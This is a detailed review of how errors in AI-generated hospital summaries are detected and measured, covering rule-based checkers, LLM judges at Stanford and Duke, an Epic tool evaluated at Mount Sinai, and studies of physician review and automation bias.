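| Presence | The summary leaves out an important event | Antibiotics in the record only |

A claim that fails any test is Not Supported. Only the number, negation and time tests check for conflicts between the summary and the record. The mutual exclusion test checks for contradictions within a summary, and the last two tests check for omissions.

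On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of hospital stays, Zeba and colleagues report a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. These figures measure how well the module identifies supported claims, not errors. The published results imply these counts:

| | Correct label: Supported | Correct label: Not Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Module: Supported | 2,340 | 288 |
| Module: Not Supported | 502 | 656 |

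As an error detector, the module therefore had a recall of 69% (656 of 944) and a precision of 57% (656 of 1,158). Its headline F1 of 0.856 was slightly lower than the 0.858 that a program accepting every claim would have had, because three quarters of the claims were Supported.

A clinician made the reference labels by reviewing the module's verdicts, so the labels probably favored the module. The NHS medication reviews had the same weakness.

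The 944 Not Supported claims were also probably not all false or baseless. Two clinicians rated the same summaries for factual accuracy and gave 65 of the 104 the top score, "fully supported". If those ratings were right and all 944 claims were false or baseless, the other 39 summaries would contain about 24 such claims each, though the average summary had only 36 claims. Many of the labels may reflect omissions, bad matches or mistakes in splitting the text.

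The researchers removed each test in turn to measure its contribution. Without the number test, recall for supported claims fell from 0.82 to 0.66. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the module rejects a claim if it fails any one test. Under that rule, removing a test could only lead the module to accept more claims, so recall should not fall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which tests matter.

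Zeba and colleagues also rank their module (79.1% accuracy) above DOSSIER (78.6%), but the two systems checked different claims, and the labels were made in different ways. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 75% on the module's test and 50% on DOSSIER's.

In the invented chart, the result of the check depends on which entry the module pairs with each claim. As with VeriFact's search, the closest match for "takes warfarin" is the admission list, and the closest match for "creatinine peaked at 1.1" is probably the result from 1 March. The module would then pass both claims, because it would never compare the first with the stop order or the second with the result of 2.3.

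The module would probably reject a correct "203 µmol/L", since the number test rejects any difference in unit and the paper describes no conversion. The time test should catch "switched to apixaban on 3 March" if the module splits it into stopping the old drug and starting apixaban, because the summary puts both on the same day and the chart puts the stop first. The time test would miss "started apixaban on 4 March", which has the wrong date but keeps the two events in the right order.

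### Facts outside the tables

Code can check a claim only against data entered in a form it can read. Kwon and colleagues compared notes with tables in 2026 and found that the tables had no matching evidence for 49% of the discrepancies, while the rest were direct conflicts. In nurses' notes, missing evidence accounted for 58% of the discrepancies. Treating empty results with caution, as DOSSIER does, is therefore sensible, but it leaves many claims for a person to check. Zhang and colleagues did not test claims about the free text of notes.

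An outdated drug list is more dangerous than a missing entry, because the query returns a definite wrong answer. If the 3 March order had been only in a doctor's note, the "stopped" column for warfarin would be blank and the query would list both drugs as active. A query would also have repeated the language model's mistake about ramipril and quinapril in the NHS medication reviews, where only a written note gave the true status. In *EHRCon*, Kwon and colleagues do not assume that either the note or the database is correct, and label each pair only as consistent or inconsistent.

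Vague claims such as "kidney function improved" are also difficult to check, because a programmer has to decide which results to compare and how large a change counts. A query comparing the first and last creatinine results in the invented chart would find a rise from 1.1 to 2.3 and might reject the claim. But the last result is from 4 March, and the kidneys could have recovered by 7 March, so the right verdict is "unsupported". *EHRCon* left statements such as "BP was stable" out of its main experiments because a database can record them in too many ways.

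A judge model can interpret such phrases and recognize "blood thinner held" as evidence about warfarin. It can also compare degrees of certainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs its judge to count a claim as contradicted if it states as fact something the reference raises only as a possibility. Code that compares values and dates would not detect that change.

However, the judge's verdicts are less predictable than a rule's, because they can change with the wording of its instructions or the order of the evidence, as happened in the scribe census and with VeriFact. A faulty rule produces the same error each time. For example, a wrong conversion factor would affect every creatinine result from a laboratory. This could cause many false alarms, but it would also make the fault easier to find and correct.

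Kwon and colleagues combine the two approaches in their EHR-INSPECTOR system. A language model uses search tools to retrieve table entries by time or value, then decides whether they agree with the note. Before checking, it excludes past events and future plans, which the tables for the current stay would not contain. Without this filter, precision fell from 72% to 63% in one test.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system found and correctly classified 77% of the items in discharge summaries, compared with 49% for the group's earlier method, which had the model write SQL queries. The new system's most common error was reaching a verdict before gathering enough evidence. A database query covers every row of the tables it names, so it can't stop early, but it doesn't search anywhere else.

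## Monitoring chart questions at Stanford and Duke

Stanford and Duke have each built a system that lets hospital staff ask questions about a patient's chart in plain language. Both have used a judge model to count how often the answers contradict the chart, and Duke's researchers checked some of the model's judgments by hand.

### How a chart enters ChatEHR

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's system, ChatEHR, which opens in a tab inside the electronic health record. The user chooses which kinds of data to load, such as notes, orders or laboratory results, and for what period. Software then assembles the chart and puts it into a model's context window, with an instruction to answer only from the chart.

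The largest charts run to 20 million tokens. If a chart is too long for the model's context window, ChatEHR splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the responses. This avoids dropping old notes, but it can separate entries that belong together. If the invented patient's admission list went into one part and the order stopping warfarin into another, one response could list warfarin as current, and the combining step would have to detect the conflict. More than half of the sessions also load records from other institutions, which may contain outdated drug lists.

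Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. They first had to watch a training video that stressed the need to verify answers. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and staff held about 23,000 sessions. Roughly 30% of their requests were for summaries.

### Counting errors in real sessions

No fixed benchmark can anticipate everything staff might ask, so Shah and colleagues sampled real sessions. They took 10% of those held between 9 September and 1 December 2025 and examined the 719 responses that were summaries. Their method adapts VeriFact:

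1. Software cuts the summary and the chart into overlapping passages of 500 characters.
2. For each passage of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 passages from the chart with the most similar meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether the retrieved passages support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage, and explains its verdict in a sentence or two.
4. A second prompt sorts the facts that failed into "inaccuracies" (contradictions) and "hallucinations" (unsupported claims).

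The average summary had 1.60 contradictions and 0.73 unsupported claims. At that rate, the roughly 7,100 summaries staff requested in those twelve weeks would contain about 11,000 flagged contradictions.

The flags were unevenly spread. Half of the summaries had at most one flag of either kind, so the other half must have averaged about four. If flags had fallen at random, only about a third of summaries would have had so few. Some charts or requests are probably much harder than others, but the paper does not identify which. User ratings give only a hint, with 73% positive for summaries of a patient's history and 96% positive for answers about barriers to discharge. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback.

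In an earlier pilot, a manual review found that most errors involved events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misread plans of care, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem. In that pilot, the automated method flagged 1.75 contradictions and 0.74 unsupported claims per summary. The later figure for contradictions is slightly lower, but chance or a different mix of users could explain the difference.

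### What the two labels cover

Contradictions made up 69% of the errors flagged at Stanford but a minority in most of the other evidence. For example, they were 8 of the 29 errors in discharge instructions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 7 of the 45 flags CuraView raised on summaries written by Meditron. Long charts contain more outdated entries and more numbers to mix up, which may explain some of the difference.

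The method could also account for some of it. The second prompt defines an inaccuracy broadly enough to include misstated certainty, such as a probable diagnosis reported as definite. The model given this prompt also receives only the summary and the explanations from the previous step, not the chart. If an explanation reads "the sources do not confirm a dose of 5 mg", the model has no way to determine whether the chart gives a different dose or none at all.

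The judge in the previous step receives only part of a long chart. Two hundred passages of 500 characters come to about 25,000 tokens. Around two thirds of ChatEHR queries involved at least 120,000 tokens, so for most queries the judge could receive no more than about a fifth of the material for any one passage. As with VeriFact, missed evidence would cause false alarms.

Outdated entries can also cause false alarms. Neither prompt includes instructions for weighing an old entry against a newer one. Like CuraView's judge, the model could therefore flag a true statement that the patient no longer takes warfarin.

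Shah and colleagues do not report how often Gemini's verdicts were right. VeriFact's rate of agreement with clinicians is not a substitute for that figure, because that test used a different judge model, different prompts and a different way of splitting the text.

### The Scout trial

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues first tested Duke's system with staff, then examined its errors. Scout's language model plans a search, calls separate tools for notes, laboratory results and other data, and writes an answer that links each claim to its source. For notes, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage.

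Senior physicians from seven specialties each designed a task from their own field, such as preparing a cancer patient's history for a meeting of specialists, and chose ten charts for it. Twenty staff members then each completed one task on all ten charts, for a total of 200 cases. They used Scout for five charts and the record system alone for the other five, and the researchers randomized which came first.

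The geometric mean time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). These times include any checking the participants chose to do.

The physician who had designed each task graded the results without knowing which ones involved Scout. Accuracy averaged 8.28 out of 10 with Scout and 8.08 without, a difference of 0.20 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61). Scout met the criterion for "non-inferior" accuracy because the whole interval lay above −0.5, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Completeness was 8.23 with Scout and 7.39 without.

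The grades describe what participants submitted after any checking, so they don't measure the accuracy of Scout's own answers. A submission could also contradict the chart and still score 8. For example, listing a drug's previous dose instead of the current one counts on the grading scale as a minor inaccuracy that routine review would catch.

### Duke's check of its judge

Gao and colleagues next had GPT-4.1 judge Scout's own outputs for the 70 charts, using Stanford's exact prompts. The judge first compared each group of related statements with the passages Scout had cited. If it found an unsupported fact, it checked again using the full text of the relevant documents. It flagged 24 contradictions and 27 unsupported claims, and flagged neither in 47 of the outputs (67%).

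For five patients, the researchers checked every claim by hand.

| Judge's verdict | Supported, by hand check | Not supported, by hand check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Flagged | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Only 6 of the 17 flags were right, a precision of 35%. Two of those six were on claims that were true but lacked a citation leading to the evidence. The other four (24% of all flags) were on claims that were wrong, including outdated information that newer documents contradicted and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

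Some false alarms occurred because the judge overlooked evidence that Scout had cited correctly, or treated a fair paraphrase as an error. Others occurred because it flagged missing details that nobody had asked for. In one explanation, it listed chronic periodontitis, a gum disease, among the conditions it could not verify, then wrote that the problem list confirmed it.

The judge caught all six errors in these five outputs, but six errors is a small sample. A detector that catches only 54% of errors would catch all six about once in 40 tries.

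The five outputs also had unusually many flags. They contained 17 of the 51, or 3.4 per output, compared with 0.5 per output in the other 65. The judge's precision on more typical outputs could be higher or lower.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

The judge wrongly flagged 11 of the 181 claims that the chart supported, or 6%. At this rate, false alarms can outnumber actual errors when errors are rare.

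Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. It catches 9 of the errors and also flags about 50 of the 990 correct claims. A reviewer therefore receives about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real, for a precision of 15%. In general:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is the share of claims that are wrong, r is recall, and f is the share of correct claims that the detector flags. When errors are rare, precision depends far more on f than on r. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 17%, whereas cutting f to 0.5% would lift it to about 65%.

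A detector with 15% precision can still save work. The clinicians who labeled claims for VeriFact took about two and a half minutes per claim. At that pace, reviewing 59 alarms would take about two and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 claims would take about 42 hours. But a clinician who finds five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

False alarms matter in a different way when a hospital uses the detector to estimate an error rate. The detector in this example flags 5.9% of claims although only 1% are wrong, so reporting the flagged share as the error rate would overstate the problem nearly sixfold. If q is the flagged share, the hospital can correct for this:

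π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With q at 5.85%, f at 5% and r at 90%, the formula returns the true 1%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the hospital believed f was 4%, it would estimate that 2.2% of claims were wrong, more than double the true figure. Measuring an f of about 5% to within half a percentage point would require hand-checking around 7,300 correct claims. Duke checked 181, which leaves a range for f of roughly 3% to 11%.

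### What this implies for Stanford's figures

Stanford and Duke used the same prompts, but much else differed.

| | ChatEHR (Stanford) | Scout (Duke) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged | 719 summaries from real sessions | 70 outputs for trial tasks |
| Judge model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| Evidence given to the judge | Up to 200 similar passages | Cited passages, then full documents if needed |
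| Contradictions flagged per output | 1.60 | 0.34 |
| Unsupported claims flagged per output | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The lower rates at Duke don't show that Scout is more faithful to the chart, because the tasks, judges and evidence were all different. GPT-4.1 may also judge Scout leniently because Scout runs on models from the same family.

Duke's hand check shows that Stanford's figures could consist largely of false alarms. The five outputs at Duke averaged 37 claims. If ChatEHR's summaries were about as long, the detector in the example above would raise about 2.2 alarms per summary, of which only 0.3 would be real. Stanford reported 2.33. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since the example's rates are invented, but a count of that size could include very few real errors.

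If Duke's precision of 35% applied to Stanford's 1.60 contradictions per summary, about 0.6 per summary would be real. The confidence interval for that precision, 14% to 62%, gives a range of 0.2 to 1.0. This range assumes that the two judges were equally reliable and that false alarms were as common among contradictions as among unsupported claims. Gao and colleagues do not report how the 11 false alarms divided between the two labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a better judge than GPT-4.1, though it had less of the chart to work with. Stanford's judge could also have missed errors, which would make the true number higher than estimated.

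The figure of 1.60 is therefore best read as a count of flagged claims. If the judge, the prompts and the kinds of request stay the same, a sudden rise after a model update would still be a good reason to investigate. To turn the count into an error rate, Stanford would need clinicians to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged claims.

### Mount Sinai's evaluation of an Epic tool

A Mount Sinai preprint posted in August 2026 reports a much larger automated count. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summary tool from the record-system vendor Epic, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. IP Insights appears to be the tool that *From Flood to Focus* (2026) calls Inpatient Insights, which Inova Health System has also adopted.

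The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", which are similar to VeriFact's atomic claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on 5 more, and then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, or about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary. This rate does not separate contradictions from unsupported claims, so Yesil Science overstates the result by calling nearly one in eight facts "fabricated".

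The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in the five test summaries and disagreed on 9. If it disagreed equally often on the other summaries, the true error rate would be between 8.7% and 14.8%, depending on whether the disagreements were false alarms or missed errors. At most about a quarter of its flags would then be false, a much better result than Duke's. But this estimate depends on only five summaries. Also, if about 12% of the units were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with physicians on 88% of them all.

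The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Many notes repeat one another, so a summary can still be correct, but the tool could easily miss a note recording that a doctor had stopped a drug. Yesil Science does not specify whether the detector compared the summaries with the whole chart or only with the notes the tool had used. If it checked only those notes, some flagged units could be true statements that other notes would support, which affects how to interpret the 11.79%.

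The summaries also varied when the tool generated them a second time. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. This figure is not an error rate, because two summaries can select different facts and both be accurate. But with this much variation, a hospital that checks one version learns little about the next.

### What citations add

In the Mount Sinai evaluation, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Links to the source could make verification much faster, because clinicians could check a claim without searching the chart. Scout already provides these links, and Stanford plans to add them to ChatEHR.

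The Duke trial doesn't show how much citations help, because no group used Scout without them. Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale with Scout, although the graders found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of facts they did not find themselves, even when they can open the evidence with one click.

A citation is most useful when a doctor can check the claim against one passage. A link from "started apixaban on 5 March" to the order would let the doctor confirm the drug and the date in seconds. A link can also expose an invented fact, because no passage in the record would support it. But a missing citation is weak evidence of an error, as the two true claims without links at Duke show.

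Outdated facts are harder to catch this way. "Takes warfarin" could link to the admission list, and a doctor who opened the link would find warfarin there, even though the claim contradicts the chart. Similarly, "creatinine peaked at 1.1" could link to the real result from 1 March. The outdated claims in Duke's hand check were errors of this kind. A better evidence card would show the source's date and any later entries for the same drug or test.

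Citations can mislead an automated judge in the same way. Duke's judge reads the full documents only if the cited passages fail to support a statement. If Scout cited the admission list for "takes warfarin", the statement could pass the first step, and the judge would never compare it with the stop order. The hand check found no such miss, but it covered only five patients. Running the second step on every claim about a drug's status would close this gap but would take more computation.

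A hospital also can't count on citations to catch errors if few people open them. A common worry is automation bias, which *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes as a tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. Shah and colleagues warn that staff may verify less as they get used to the tool, and recommend monitoring how often users view the source documents.

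## Doctors reviewing hospital summaries written by AI

In most hospitals that use AI to write summaries, the main safeguard is a clinician who reads the draft before signing it. Three studies of discharge summaries provide evidence on how well this works. One followed doctors who used the drafts in their normal work, one gave residents three minutes to edit each draft, and one counted errors before any editing.

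### Ten weeks of drafts at Stanford

MedAgentBrief is a Stanford system that drafts the hospital course section of discharge summaries. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes its three steps:

1. A model writes a first draft from the admission note and the final progress note.
2. It reads the remaining progress notes in chronological order, adds important information to the draft, and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
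3. It looks for unsupported claims and corrects them, and the tags become links to the notes.

The second step could bring back outdated facts. If the invented patient's final progress note listed apixaban, the first draft would probably be right, but the model would then read earlier notes that list warfarin and could change the entry. The third step might not catch the mistake, because a note supports the warfarin entry. Like VeriFact, the system read only notes, not orders.

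The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 24-bed unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025, and JAMA Network Open published the results in May 2026. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that 11 physicians received new drafts by email every morning and could ignore them. The system wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges. Physicians used its text, after editing, in 219 of the final summaries (57%).

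Physicians also gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. An "inaccuracy" is probably close to a contradiction, and a "hallucination" to an unsupported claim. The final check targets unsupported claims, which may be why hallucinations were much rarer. The physicians judged that 88 of the summaries had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, 11 had some potential for mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

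These figures probably miss some errors. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so the worst drafts may be underrepresented. Physicians could also report only the errors they noticed, so any they missed would not be in the data. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's conclusion that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but the researchers learned of the omissions through that same review.

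The physicians had an advantage over most reviewers in other studies because they were treating the patients. A doctor who stopped warfarin on Tuesday may notice on Saturday that the draft still lists it, without opening the chart. Memory helps less after a handover. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most useful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge, but those are the patients whose drafts a doctor is least able to check from memory.

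### The antibiotic case

The summary rated as likely to cause moderate harm described a patient as moving from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later concluded that the summary posed no risk.

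This error is best classed as an omission. The record shows that the patient stopped one drug and started the other, and adding the missing facts would correct the summary. However, a move from intravenous to oral antibiotics usually implies that treatment of the same infection is continuing, and the record contradicts that implication. If the summary had stated outright that the oral drug was treating the infection, the error would have been a contradiction.

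VeriFact or a similar checker could find support for both events and pass the sentence. A doctor reading only the summary would also see nothing odd, because such a switch is routine. The next doctor might then stop the preventive drug when a course of treatment would normally end.

### Three minutes to edit at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a summarization tool built into Epic's record system at NYU Langone Health. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two hospital course summaries, one written by the patient's clinicians and one generated by the tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

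Ten residents edited both versions without being told which was which. A resident had 10 minutes to read the patient's chart and then 3 minutes to improve each version. Eight attending physicians then read the chart for 10 minutes and compared the edited versions, with two attendings judging each pair.

The researchers measured editing as the minimum number of character changes needed to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text. By this measure, residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% of the text in the physicians' versions.

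Residents removed about as much text from the AI drafts as from the physicians' drafts (396 characters against 422) but added much less (197 against 359). They may have found less to add, since the AI drafts were longer and attendings later rated the edited ones as more complete. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that residents checked the AI drafts less carefully.

The attendings did not count errors. They judged which version of each pair was freer of "confabulations", a term that covered any erroneous entry.

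| Judgment | Evaluations (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Physician's version much freer of errors | 9 |
| Physician's version slightly freer of errors | 43 |
| No difference | 129 |
| AI version freer of errors | 19 |

The attendings preferred the physician's version in 52 of the 71 cases where they saw a difference. They attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool had produced its text from summaries of summaries because the models of the time could not process a whole chart, and Small and colleagues report that this often scrambled the chronology. Longer context windows have since made that workaround unnecessary.

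The attendings saw only the edited texts, so residents had either left these errors in or introduced them during review. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians short of time to make more documentation errors. They list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the prompt, how the tool processed notes, the model's training data and the study design.

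The results can't separate automation bias from the simpler explanation that the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with. If residents caught the same share of errors in both versions, more would still remain in the AI text. Testing for automation bias would require counting the errors before and after editing. Residents also didn't know for certain which text came from a model, so any bias would have had to come from the polish of the writing rather than from trust in AI. William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review that the tool "can convince clinicians" that its output is correct.

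### Errors before editing

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, counted errors in unedited drafts. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes from 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and compared its summaries with those the patients' physicians had written. Two hospitalists independently checked each summary against the full set of notes, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it, and a third physician merged their findings.

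| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions account for about four fifths of the gap. The physicians' summaries contained slightly more hallucinations, though the difference could be due to chance. As in Hegselmann and colleagues' data, some of these hallucinations may be true facts missing from the notes.

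Reviewers rated the potential harm of individual errors about the same for both groups, averaging 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians on a scale from 0 to 7. The model's summaries as a whole averaged 0.84, compared with 0.36 for physicians' summaries, probably because they contained more errors. Both summary averages are below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse, and all but one of these eleven were omissions.

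If the inaccuracies were spread at random, an average of 0.93 per summary would put at least one in about 60% of the model's summaries. Physicians in the Stanford pilot reported inaccuracies in only 20%. The Stanford drafts may well have been better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a newer model and the workflow had a checking step. Some of the difference could also be errors that the physicians didn't notice. They filled in a feedback form during a working day, while Williams and colleagues had two reviewers search each summary for errors with all the notes in front of them.

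### The time a full check takes

A wrong drug, dose or reason in an AI summary can read as convincingly as a correct one. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, an AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A reader who checked only whether the dose had gone up would have missed the error.

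Checking every claim against the chart is slow. In 2024, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel studied 100 medical summaries by GPT-4o and Llama-3 and found hallucinations in almost all of them (MedCity News, 2024). A well-trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Mendel has an interest in showing that manual checking is slow, because it makes Hypercube, a system for detecting such errors (Xtalks). Still, the figure is plausible, since clinicians working at the pace of those in VeriFact would check about 37 claims in 92 minutes.

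Checking one summary for each of the 384 discharges in the Stanford pilot, at 92 minutes per summary, would have taken about 590 hours. That is more than eight hours every day for a single 24-bed unit. A doctor could work faster, because correcting errors takes less time than labeling them for research, but probably not fast enough to check everything.

In a pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, seven physicians had earlier data for comparison. The largest fall in median time per summary was from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, and two of the seven became slower. Yet nearly a third of clinicians estimated that the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, TechTarget reports. The researchers think that checking and revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one, which might also explain why average burnout scores fell.

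Doctors have so little time to review each summary that it makes sense to start with the claims where an error could do the most harm, such as current drugs, doses and the results that guided treatment. After its study, NYU Langone added links from each statement to its source. These make checking faster but can point to outdated entries.

### How many errors doctors catch

Few studies have measured directly how many known errors clinicians find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census of AI scribes, collect some of the results:

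- Two doctors had accuracies of 81% and 69% on *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of clinical texts that each contain one error or none. The texts come without a source document, so the doctors had to rely on medical knowledge.
- Clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of omissions.
- Radiologists' detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

None of these figures measures how often a doctor working at normal speed notices that a summary contradicts a long chart. Hegselmann and colleagues' study gives a rough indication for short documents. If the result means that both medical students found 59% of the errors that either one found, and they searched independently, each caught about 74% of the errors. The students were looking for errors and had plenty of time and a short source text, so a doctor with a full chart and less time would probably catch fewer.

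Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that having people check notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are easier to spot than the wrong drug in a fluent sentence.

A randomized trial gives the clearest evidence that errors in AI text can influence doctors, though it tested diagnosis rather than agreement with a record. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on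 AI.

Whether doctors edit a draft is a poor measure of whether they checked it, because a correct draft needs no edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors signed nearly 15% of notes in the pilot without edits and describes this as a sign of automation bias. However, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, so many of the unedited notes may have been fine.

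Omissions are hard to catch by reading, and judge models often miss them too. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one fact. The judges ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when it had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of correct notes.

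A doctor could use this method by listing the drugs that changed during the stay, according to the chart, and then looking for each one in the draft. For the invented patient, the list would show that warfarin was stopped and apixaban was started. Comparing the list with the draft would reveal that one change is missing and another is wrong.

### Comparing AI with doctors fairly

A common reply to these findings is that doctors also make mistakes, and their notes do contain errors. *MEDEC* cites a 2020 US survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding an error. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes from two public collections, written by clinicians as reference answers, and found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their audit was strict about missing facts,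 however, and such counts depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions, as the scribe census showed.

Some direct comparisons find little difference in accuracy. In the study of simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. Doctors rated both similarly for correctness, but found the AI summaries less complete and trusted them less.

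None of these comparisons quite answers the practical question of whether the record contains fewer errors when doctors start from an AI draft. Williams and colleagues compared unedited model drafts with doctors' finished summaries, which favors the doctors if a hospital always edits its drafts. The NYU study compared edited texts, but clinicians caring for the patient had written one of them, while the residents who edited the AI draft had only 10 minutes with the chart.

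A fairer trial would randomly assign discharges to be written with or without an AI draft, by the treating doctors and under normal time pressure. Several reviewers who didn't know which summaries started from AI drafts would compare each signed summary with the whole chart, and count contradictions, unsupported claims and omissions separately. They should also ask the doctor about any claim that isn't in the chart, so that true but unrecorded details don't count as errors. NYU Langone has announced a randomized trial that will compare note quality and time spent on notes between clinicians with and without the tool.
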